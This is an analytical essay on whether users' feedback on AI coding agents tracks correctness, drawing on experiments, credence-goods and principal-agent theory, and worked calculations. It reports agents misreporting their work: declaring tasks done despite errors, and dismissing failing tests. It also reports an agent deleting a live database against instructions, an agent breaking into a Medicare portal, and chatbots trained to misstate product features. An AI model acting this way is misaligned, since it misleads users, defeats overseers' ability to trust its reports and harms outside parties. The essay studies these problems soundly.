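# Whether AI agents with observable outcomes make user feedback more sensitive to correctness

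## The question and the terms needed to answer it

User feedback on an AI system is any reaction by its users that the developer can learn from. It can be explicit, such as a rating or a complaint, or implicit, such as when a programmer keeps the code, comes back the next day or renews the subscription. Companies use these reactions to choose between versions of a model and to train new ones, so it matters whether people approve of correct work more often than wrong work. That link is rather weak for chatbots, which only reply in text. Many newer AI products are agents, which pursue a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or using websites, with results that a user can look at. It is an open question whether this makes feedback more sensitive to correctness, and most of the evidence comes from programming.

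Suppose an online shop's checkout page applies a discount twice if the customer reloads it. A programmer pastes the function she suspects into a chatbot, which replies with an explanation and a dozen lines of replacement code. She can immediately read the code and see the answer's wording, length and apparent confidence. But she learns whether the fix works only by putting it into the shop, starting the shop and reloading the page.

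An agent gets the same request in one sentence. It searches the project, changes three files, writes a new test, runs the whole test suite and reports that the bug is gone and all 48 tests pass. The programmer now has far more than the chatbot gave her: the agent's message, the changed lines, the log of commands, the test results and a running shop where she can try the discount. The test results and the reloaded page are observable outcomes, meaning results she can see without redoing the work. But she did not choose the tests, and she may never open the shop.

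Chat users see outcomes too, so the contrast between chat and agents is less clear than it looks. In spring 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, gave 20 students similar tasks to do with GitHub Copilot, which was then mainly an autocomplete and chat tool, and with an agent called OpenHands. The students always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to ask the agent to run it and explain what it had changed. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one said that the bad code and errors made the changes understandable. So an agent adds observable outcomes, but it also does much of the evidence-gathering that users would otherwise do themselves.

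### How a session runs, and which reactions it produces

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model calls a tool, the software executes the call, appends the result to everything that came before and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

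That closing message is the completion report, and the same model that did the work writes it. The loop Bolin describes has no step that checks the report against the files. Bolin also points out that the main product of a turn is often the changed code on the user's machine. A user who reads only the report is in the same position as someone judging a chat answer.

How much an agent does between a request and a note varies a lot. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The logs hold about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine tool calls per prompt.

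Developers can collect several kinds of user reaction to an agent's work. The oldest is the rating, which can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Pushback is a user message that corrects the agent's work, rejects it or reports a failure in it. Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into these three categories and count interruptions separately. One advantage of pushback is that developers don't have to ask for it. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of a coding assistant inside Google, for instance, looks for feedback in the sentiment of programmers' ordinary prompts.

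Other measures track what users do with the code. Code survival is the share of an agent's code that is still there at some later point, so it depends on which point is chosen. Baumann and colleagues measure it at the commit, when the programmer saves a version to the project's history. They report two figures, one that counts code the agent itself overwrote as lost and one that doesn't. A later point is the merge, when a project's maintainers accept a proposed change (a pull request). Retention, meaning whether the customer returns, and payment come later still.

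None of these reactions directly measures correctness. Users may keep code because it is good or because nobody read it, and silence after a completion report may mean satisfaction or inattention.

### Correctness sensitivity

To compare chatbots with agents one needs a measure that separates these possibilities. Correctness sensitivity is the probability that users approve correct work minus the probability that they approve wrong work:

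correctness sensitivity = P(approve | correct) − P(approve | wrong)

"Approve" means whichever reaction is being measured, such as a thumbs-up, a merge, or the absence of pushback. The value is 1 if users approve all correct work and no incorrect work, 0 if approval is unrelated to correctness, and negative if users approve incorrect work at a higher rate than correct work.

Suppose the chatbot offers ten fixes, five correct and five wrong, and the programmer approves four of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones. Her average satisfaction is 60%, and sensitivity is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. She then switches to an agent that gets eight out of ten fixes right, and she approves all ten. Her average satisfaction rises to 100%, partly because the work is better. But sensitivity falls to 8/8 − 2/2 = 0, so her approvals no longer help identify the two wrong fixes.

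Satisfaction can also stay the same while correctness improves. The students in the study by Chen and colleagues completed 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, but their answers about satisfaction showed no clear preference for the agent. The study had only twenty students, and satisfaction also depends on things like waiting time and the feeling of control. Still, a company that tracked only satisfaction would have missed most of the difference in correct work.

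### What ratings of chat answers reward

In chat, which serves as the baseline, user feedback is probably sensitive to correctness, but only slightly, and it also depends a good deal on other traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits win votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Confident statements scored 0.10, while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. A confidence label alone also has an effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment with answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine, participants rated answers labeled high-confidence as more accurate than those labeled low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62). Actual correctness had a detectable but tiny effect (a partial eta squared of 0.007, or under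 1% of the variance that other factors left over).

Agreement is the other well-known distortion, but the evidence on it conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers, those that affirm what the user already believes, 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal for GPT-4o. Users in the trial seemed to like the result, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of launch because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions with a chatbot's advice. Participants rated a more sycophantic version less useful and less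 enjoyable, and somewhat fewer wanted to use it again. However, the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may offer close to the amount of validation that users like best. That would reconcile the findings, since users would reward agreement only up to a point.

### Visible failures and silent defects

How sensitive user feedback on agents is to correctness depends on whether users can see the errors. A visible failure is an error that produces a signal the user sees in ordinary use, such as a failing test, a crash, or a page that does not load. A silent defect is an error that occurs while every check the user sees still passes. If the agent's fix breaks the checkout page, the programmer will know within a minute. If the discount now works but refunds go out at the full price, and no test covers refunds, she may not find out until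 the accountant notices.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, based an experiment on this distinction. Their coding agent returned correct code that passed the checks, wrong code that also passed them, or wrong code that failed them with a comment pointing out the problem. To find the silent defects, participants had to inspect the code, reason about the requirements or write their own tests. Whether an error is silent depends on both the error and the checks, so the refund bug would stop being silent if someone added a refund test.

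In a long sequence of actions, an error can be silent at first and become visible later. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's command to enter the project folder failed at step 2 without any output. The agent took the empty result for success and built a website in the wrong place. By step 6 it had committed itself to the mistake, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23, so the run would have looked healthy to a user who checked it at step 15.

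Running the agent again does not always help users spot errors either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that a model's silently wrong fixes were nearly identical across runs, because the model misread the task the same way each time. A user who treats agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would be misled by these errors, which are also the hardest to see.

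An agent's explanation can lead users to discount a failure they can see. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents, including some built on models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, by having them add features to a project in stages. In 367 stages the agent finished with tests still failing, and in 321 of those it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Some of those statements may be true, but they give the user a reason to ignore a failing test, and someone without the time to investigate will often accept it.

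An agent that runs tests before it finishes will fix many of its visible failures before anyone sees them. A larger share of the remaining errors will then be silent, so the probability that users approve wrong work can rise even when users are as careful as before and the agent makes fewer mistakes.

### The two hypotheses

On the optimistic view, chat ratings track correctness badly because raters never see the consequences. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises such an argument by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, that human feedback is useful when it is based on the results of an action, such as how a cake tastes. A chat user is like someone who judges the cake by reading the recipe. Some developers hold a similar view of their own products. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, call users "the most faithful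 verifiers" of a coding agent, since users know what they wanted and judge the work by whether it is useful to them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an article from the code-editor company Cursor, expect feedback to become "crisper" as users come to judge complete outcomes.

The confidence-label experiment offers some evidence that people care about correctness when they know which answers are right. Once participants learned this, correctness had by far the largest effect on their impressions of the chatbot (partial eta squared = 0.59). But the experimenters told them this directly, and a passing test is a much less reliable sign of correctness.

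The pessimistic view starts from that gap. An agent's user sees more evidence, but much of it consists of tests the agent chose and a report the agent wrote, after a process too long for the user to follow. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, gives examples from one researcher's daily work. In one, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, the script printed errors, and the agent reported the task as done. The researcher discovered the problem when trying to use the machines. The essay argues more broadly that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check. Its evidence comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and from unusually difficult, autonomous tasks. The researcher expects such problems to be much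 rarer in ordinary programming under close supervision.

Each view could be right about different kinds of work. Users can see whether a web page loads more easily than they can see whether a statistical analysis is right. The optimistic view depends on easily checked work being common among the tasks people pay agents to do, and on users checking it.

The answer matters because approval feeds back into what companies build. Let c be the share of work that is correct, p the probability that users approve correct work and q the probability that they approve wrong work. Overall approval is then

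A = c·p + (1 − c)·q

If the company makes one more percentage point of the work correct, A rises by p − q points, which is the correctness sensitivity. If it instead makes wrong work more convincing, so that q rises by one point, A rises by 1 − c points. In the chatbot example, with c = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, a one-point rise in c raises A by 0.4 points and a one-point rise in q raises it by 0.5, though the two may take different amounts of effort. In the agent example, the company could repair both broken fixes without gaining any approvals.

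The more sensitive user feedback is to correctness, the more commercial pressure favours AI that works over AI that only appears to work. This pressure may well differ by type of error. Redwood Research expects fairly quick progress on failures that are easy to notice and measure. It doubts that commercial incentives alone will deal with the rest, though it isn't certain.

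## What theory predicts when users can see results

Economists have built several models of the trouble buyers have judging work they don't fully understand, in settings such as car repairs, medical treatment and employment. These models help identify what determines whether user feedback is more sensitive to correctness for agents than for chatbots, but they don't settle the question. They suggest that the answer will differ between parts of the same piece of work.

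### Which qualities users can judge

In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can tell how good they are. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, by inspecting it before they pay, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Its typical example was repair work, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) also lists the provision of software.

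Most products mix all three, so it is more useful to classify a product's attributes than the whole product. When an agent repairs the online shop's discount bug, the wording of its completion report and the number of changed lines are search attributes, since the programmer sees them before she accepts the repair. Whether the shop starts and whether the discount still doubles are experience attributes. Whether the new code is secure, whether a colleague could easily change it next year, and whether it covers every case, such as refunds, are mostly credence attributes.

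Agents make experience attributes much easier to judge than chatbots do. Credence attributes remain about as hard to judge as before, or become harder if the programmer reads less of the code.

These boundaries depend on the buyer. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Similarly, a security engineer can judge code that is opaque to someone who is vibe coding. In vibe coding, the agent writes nearly all the code and the user judges it mainly by whether the result seems to work. The boundaries also shift with time. Maintainability becomes an experience attribute once somebody has to change the code, and security becomes one once somebody breaks in.

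The usual example of a credence good is a car repair. The mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment) or bill for work he didn't do (overcharging). In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's account, the customer can observe only whether the problem still exists. If the car runs, he can't tell whether it needed the new engine. An agent that rewrites three files when a one-line change would do is overtreating, and one that reports a check it never ran is close to overcharging. Undertreatment is arguably a worse problem in software than in car repair, because an agent can remove the symptom the user complained about and leave the cause in place.

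Dulleck and colleagues tested which arrangements protect buyers in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether a buyer needed the cheap or the expensive treatment, then chose which one to provide and which price to charge. The experiment varied whether sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether they had to charge for the treatment they actually provided (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether buyers could choose among sellers (competition). Standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verifiability at most a small one. Reputation had little influence, and competition lowered prices but did not improve efficiency when sellers could undertreat.

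In earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, both reputation and competition improved efficiency in a laboratory market for experience goods. User feedback disciplines AI developers mainly through reputation and competition, so the two sets of results together suggest that it will do more to make code run than to make it secure. The comparison is limited, though, because the laboratory buyers knew only their own dealings with a seller, while real users read reviews, and one customer's security audit can inform thousands of others.

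### Rewarding the part that shows

If users can judge only some attributes of an agent's work, their approval rewards only those attributes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how such a reward affects the rest of the work. Their starting example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach what the tests covered instead.

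In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one the employer can't. The employer pays

w = αx + β, where x = t₁ + noise

Here β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus per unit of measured performance. Suppose an hour of either task is equally tiring. With any positive bonus, an hour on the measured task earns α more than an hour on the other, so the worker puts all their effort into the measured task. With no bonus, the worker still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point. The worker will also divide that work however the employer asks. A fixed wage is therefore better than a bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

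They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely penalise delay, although delays are common and disruptive. A contractor hurrying to avoid a penalty might stop being careful or helpful, and a homeowner can't easily write care and helpfulness into a contract. Commercial construction contracts often do have such penalties, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

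The result changes if the tasks help each other. When the employer can measure the first task perfectly, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much extra work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further work on that same task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and work on one task makes the other harder, with a C₁₂/C₂₂ ratio of 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, with a ratio of −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because the bonus also encourages work on the unmeasured task.

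A company that builds agents is roughly in the worker's position, with user approval as its bonus. It's not obvious whether its tasks compete. A model that understands a project better will probably write code that both runs and is more secure. But engineers who spend a month fixing crashes can't spend that month on security, and training a model to pass particular tests may not improve its work on cases the tests don't cover.

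Ratings of chat answers reward length and formatting, which are easier to see than correctness. If users can see whether the code runs, some effort should move from polish to working code, as the optimistic view predicts. The same model also allows effort to move from security to working code, and it doesn't predict which shift is larger.

Employers can also divide the job differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could similarly have a separate reviewer, human or AI, check security, and not reward that reviewer for user approval.

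### Seeing results and watching the work

The user of an agent sees both the result (the shop with its discount) and a record of the agent's behaviour (the plan, the commands, the tests it chose to write). *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that observing the consequences of an expert's actions helps, but observing the actions themselves can make the expert's decisions worse.

The expert in this model has some private evidence about the right decision and wants the employer to think well of his ability, but he doesn't know how able he is. To illustrate one of Prat's numerical examples, suppose an engineer has to say whether a machine is cracked, and half of all machines are. Half of engineers are good and always recognise a crack, but on a sound machine their evidence is no better than a coin toss. Bad engineers' evidence is no better than a coin toss on any machine.

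If the employer learns only whether the verdict was right, the engineer does best by reporting what his evidence suggests. He is then right five times out of eight, and the employer learns something about his ability.

Now let the employer see the verdict as well, and suppose she expects honest reports. The probability she assigns to his being good would be:

| Verdict | Machine is cracked | Machine is sound |
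|---|---|---|
| "Cracked" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

An engineer who says "cracked" never looks worse than one who says "sound", and looks much better if there is a crack. Engineers will therefore say "cracked" even when their evidence points to a sound machine. Without honest reporting, the best possible outcome is that engineers ignore their evidence, are right half the time, and reveal nothing about their ability.

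This doesn't always happen. If good engineers also recognised at least three quarters of the sound machines, engineers would still report honestly, and seeing the verdict would help the employer pick out the good ones. The problem arises when one kind of behaviour is a much stronger sign of ability than another.

A coding agent might look able because it writes a long plan, adds many new tests or gives a confident summary. An AI model has no career to worry about in the ordinary sense, but if developers select and train models on user approval, and users approve of work that looks like a good programmer's, this could reinforce those habits even where they don't help. The analogy leaves out one large benefit of watching, because the employer in the theoretical model can't intervene, whereas a user who sees an agent about to run a dangerous command can stop it.

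Prat also considers results that the employer sees only sometimes, or too late to be of use. When a health system is reformed, for example, the public knows the provisions at once but waits years for the effects. Fear of visible failure deters the expert from acting just to look competent. The less often the employer sees consequences, the more likely it is that watching the expert's actions will encourage conformity. For agents, this suggests that showing users the work is fairly safe where they also see whether it succeeded, and riskier for attributes such as security, where the work shown may be all they ever see.

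Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that seeing consequences can also hurt when some errors do far more harm than others, because it can push the expert towards whichever action is most likely to be right. Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar folder in its way, and deleting such folders is fine 95 times in 100. Asking the user first takes a minute, while a wrong deletion destroys a 40-hour week of work. Deleting without asking therefore loses two hours of work on average. But if feedback records only whether each choice was right, deleting scores 95% and asking looks unnecessary 95% of the time. Users who lose a week will complain more loudly than users who lose a minute, which helps, but a thumbs-down button records both complaints the same way.

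### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the visibility of errors affects correctness sensitivity. Assume that users always approve correct work, that they catch 95% of visible failures and that they catch 40% of silent defects. (The 40% is a guess, and experiments like that of Dissanayake and colleagues are needed to replace it with a measured rate.)

An early agent might get 60 of 100 tasks right, with 30 visible failures and 10 silent defects. If users catch 95% of visible failures and 40% of silent defects, they catch an average of 28.5 + 4 = 32.5 of the 40 errors. They approve the other 7.5, so sensitivity is 1 − 7.5/40, or about 0.81. The developer then improves the agent until only 2 visible failures and 8 silent defects remain. At the same detection rates, users catch an average of 1.9 + 3.2 = 5.1 of the 10 errors, and sensitivity falls to 0.51.

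Suppose a chatbot makes as many errors as the early agent, 40, but its users run little of the code, so they can see only 10 of them.

| Per 100 tasks (illustrative) | Chatbot | Early agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Visible failures | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Silent defects | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong work approved | 18.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| All work approved | 78.5 | 67.5 | 94.9 |
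| Correctness sensitivity | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Share of approved work that is wrong | 24% | 11% | 5% |

On these numbers, user feedback gets better at picking out errors in the move from chatbot to early agent, as the optimists expect, but gets worse at it as the agent improves, as the pessimists expect. The improved agent is still clearly the best product, with the fewest errors and the fewest undetected errors. A user who approves its work is also more likely to be right than before, because so much of the work is correct.

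With these detection rates, sensitivity depends only on the share v of errors that are visible:

correctness sensitivity = 0.40 + 0.55v

If the developer had halved both visible failures and silent defects, sensitivity would have stayed at 0.81. It falls because visible failures disappear faster than silent defects, and it would rise if silent defects disappeared faster.

With the same numbers, repairing a visible failure raises the chance of approval from 5% to 100%, a gain of 95 percentage points. Repairing a silent defect raises it from 60% to 100%, a gain of only 40 points. Turning a visible failure into a silent defect, for instance by suppressing an error message, raises it from 5% to 60%. That gain of 55 points is larger than the gain from repairing a silent defect. A training process that rewards approval could therefore produce this behavior even if nobody at the company intends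 it.

Silent defects account for 4 of the 32.5 errors caught with the early agent and 3.2 of the 5.1 caught with the improved agent. The developer receives far fewer complaints about the improved agent, but most of them concern the kind of error that is hardest to find. Reading them individually may therefore be more useful than tracking the approval rate.

### How the length of a run matters

The pessimistic view also relies on the length of an agent's work. If each step has an independent chance e of introducing a silent error, the chance of at least one such error in n steps is

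1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.2%, the chance is 0.2% for one step, 9.5% for 50 steps and 63% for 500. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected had about nine tool calls per prompt, which would make the chance just under 2%. On this assumption, an ordinary request is fairly safe, and the danger is in the long runs that developers increasingly advertise.

The calculation overstates the risk because agents review their work and discover many mistakes when a later command fails. If an agent repairs 80% of its silent errors before it finishes, the rate per step falls to 0.04%, and the chance that at least one remains after 500 steps falls from 63% to 18%. If final tests then catch half of the remaining errors and the agent repairs those too, the chance falls to 9.5%, the same as for 50 steps without any correction.

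Errors are also not independent. An agent that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in five places. If silent errors always came in groups of five, with the same average number per step, the chance of at least one in 500 steps would be 18% even without self-correction, but the affected runs would contain more errors on average.

Misunderstanding also limits self-correction, since an agent that misreads the request will often write tests with the same misreading, and those tests will pass. Longer runs probably produce more silent defects per task, but the formula is little help in estimating how many more, and a developer with good tests could well make a 500-step run safer than another developer's 50-step run.

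### Late harm and harm to other people

The calculation so far counts only whether users catch an error, but when they catch it also matters. Suppose users of the improved agent eventually discover 70% of the silent defects instead of 40%, because refunds fail or customers write in. Sensitivity would rise from 0.51 to 0.75 for reactions that come after these discoveries, such as cancelling a subscription, but not for ratings given at the end of the session.

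Late reactions are hard to trace to the work that caused them. A customer who cancels after six months may have approved several hundred pieces of work, and the developer may have replaced the model twice. Paying by results could tie the reaction more closely to the work, but how closely would depend on how the contract defines a result and how long the customer has to dispute it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin noticed the loss, restored the data himself and described what had happened publicly on X. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced changes, including the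 automatic separation of development and live databases.

This is close to the best case for user feedback. The damage was obvious and fast, and it affected the person giving the feedback, who also had an audience. He could even check the false statement about restoring the data by trying to restore it. A user with the same problem and no followers might have waited longer for a response.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. On 19 June 2026, it broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level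 records or personal information.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

This case apparently had no customer who could have complained. If it had, the report on medical spending might well have looked thorough, and the customer might have approved it without knowing where the figures came from. The harm fell on Services Australia, which had never asked for the work and could not rate it. Making results easier for users to see would not have changed that, because the relevant result was on somebody else's server.

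Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. The buyer has little reason to object to it, so the usual remedies are liability and regulation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans to introduce a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

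## Experiments that let people see what the code does before they judge it

If the optimistic view is right, people should judge work more accurately once they see what it does. The ideal test would give people a mix of correct and incorrect work, show the results to only half of the people, and compare what each half approves. No experiment described here does all of that for coding agents, but several do part of it. They support the optimistic view for errors that show up quickly in a small program, but offer much less support for long jobs in existing code.

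### Reading code and running it

People are bad at telling whether a program will run by reading it. For *SCCGBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write code that calls web services, annotators read 100 AI-written samples and judged whether the code could run successfully. They agreed with the automatic check only 55% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.05 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If they had rated the code, their correctness sensitivity would probably have been close to zero.

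The raters agreed closely with each other, so they weren't guessing. Surface cues led them to the same mistake of overestimating how much of the code would run. They did much better on narrow questions, such as whether the code contacted the right server (a kappa of 0.96).

Running the code should help users judge it, but how much it helps depends on what they can see. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study from before coding agents were common, illustrates this. In the study, 17 people, mostly students, used a Python editor with an AI assistant. For eight of them, the editor also displayed the value of each variable next to the code and updated it with every edit. The other nine had a Run button and an output panel. Both groups could run the code, but the first saw more of what happened inside it, with less effort.

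One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five of the assistant's suggestions were wrong. Several were nearly right but did not apply the rule for ties, so they ran without errors and printed a plausible pair of letters.

Three people with the Run button unknowingly submitted a wrong program. One had never run it. The other two had run a single suggestion on the supplied string and missed the tie, and one of those two had also relied on a code comment that wrongly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. Nobody with live values made this mistake, and five of the eight caught the problem by noticing two pairs with the same count.

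In a second task, on a table of data about dogs, three people with the Run button ran out of time before they had worked out which suggestions were correct, and again nobody with live values did. Across both tasks, there were six failures with the Run button and none with live values, but the study was so small that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.206 for each task). The assistant also used a 2022-era model, now many generations old. Every suggestion in the letter task was wrong, so that task can only show whether people approve wrong work less often, which is half of correctness sensitivity.

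The study is more useful for showing where visibility matters. In a third task, drawing a chart, both groups spent about the same share of time reading the suggestions (8% and 9%). Ferdowsi and colleagues think this is because the finished chart already showed what each line of code had done. Live values also did not help with code quality, which people cared about when they expected to reuse the code.

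### Votes cast after running both programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Chatbot Arena for code. A user types a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both programs in isolated environments and shows the results side by side. It waits until both have finished so that users don't favour the faster model. Users can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before choosing one program, a tie or "both bad".

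The site launched in February 2025 with ten models and collected about 14,000 conversations in five months. The main analysis uses 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that running the code makes preferences more reliable. In their main example, two models write code for a photo gallery. Both versions look reasonable as text, but only one produces a good-looking, working grid. Running a program also exposes crashes, blank pages and dead buttons. But the evidence for greater reliability is indirect, because all the votes in the analysis came from people who could see the programs run, and there is no matching set of votes without execution to compare them with.

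As a check, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the conversations and voted again. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). That is a good result for a public website, but it doesn't show that the votes were correct, since the annotators in *SCCGBench* were also consistent and were often wrong.

The other part comes from AI judges, which predicted the human votes with and without the programs' output and screenshots. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% with them, and most other judges also improved, although one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. This suggests that the votes depend on what the running programs display. It doesn't show that they depend on correctness, because the judges' accuracy could also rise if people voted for the better-looking page.

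The site's ranking of models has a correlation of 0.68 with the coding votes on the original Chatbot Arena, where visitors see only text and have no built-in way to run the code. Its correlation with BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs by running tests, is 0.43. If execution had made votes track correctness much better, one might have expected the site's ranking to be closer to BigCodeBench's. But the comparison covers at most ten models, and the two benchmarks use different tasks, so it's weak evidence either way.

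In 5,557 recorded sessions with web pages, games and other interactive programs, 72% of the interactions lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is long enough to find a button that does nothing, but not to find out whether a booking system sells the same seat twice when two customers click at once.

One visitor asked for an event planner and entered a test event to see whether the form worked. The visitor then asked for emojis and exciting colours because the page looked boring. This feedback is reasonable, but it shows that once the basic function works, visitors judge the two models partly on looks.

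*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalysed the votes, leaving out ties and "both bad" votes. In 41% of the pairings between models, neither model won more than 60% of the votes. The paper points out that voters also care about readability, efficiency and interface design, which running a program doesn't settle. The models may also have been about equally good. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a comparison of 31 models, functional correctness and instruction-following together predicted human preferences substantially better than either did alone. So people seem to prefer code that works and also does the other things they asked for.

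### Rating advice before and after the consequences

The clearest evidence that seeing outcomes changes feedback comes from experiments on shopping advice in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *RLHS* studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Raters usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends, so if the answer is advice, they have to predict how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic.

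Liang and colleagues write the difference as two averages of the user's utility U, meaning how well things turn out for the user:

value in foresight = average of U over what the user believes after the conversation

value in hindsight = average of U over outcomes from a model of the world that ignores the conversation

A chatbot can raise the first number but not the second by changing what the user believes, because nothing it tells the user affects the simulated facts. This holds even if the model of the world is somewhat inaccurate.

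To train a chatbot on this principle, the researchers set up an imaginary shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and the shop offers three televisions. The chatbot knows all their features, but the customer has to ask. A larger AI model played the customer. It talked to two chatbots and decided what to buy from each, if anything. In the ordinary version, it then chose the chatbot whose service it preferred. In the hindsight version, it learned whether each purchase met the customer's requirement before choosing. Each version produced 10,000 comparisons for training.

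The score for true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest product with that feature, divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for utility. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

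They then recruited 200 people and assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
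| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots differ by more than a point in the second row, but a company that saw only the first row would have concluded that they were equally good. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating also did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47).

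This strongly supports the optimistic view, but buyers received a definite and correct answer about the one feature they needed, which software tests rarely provide.

Liang and colleagues also report a failure of their method that matters for agents. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest possible price. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one and described it as the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. Utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but nothing the customer saw afterwards would reveal that they could have spent $180 less. Economists would call this a credence-goods problem. Similarly, a programmer who sees that a fix works doesn't see the simpler fix that the agent could have made.

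The timing of the feedback matters too. The mathematical analysis in the paper gives a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging after N steps instead of waiting indefinitely. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the share of the total possible value that lies beyond those steps is

γ^(N+1)

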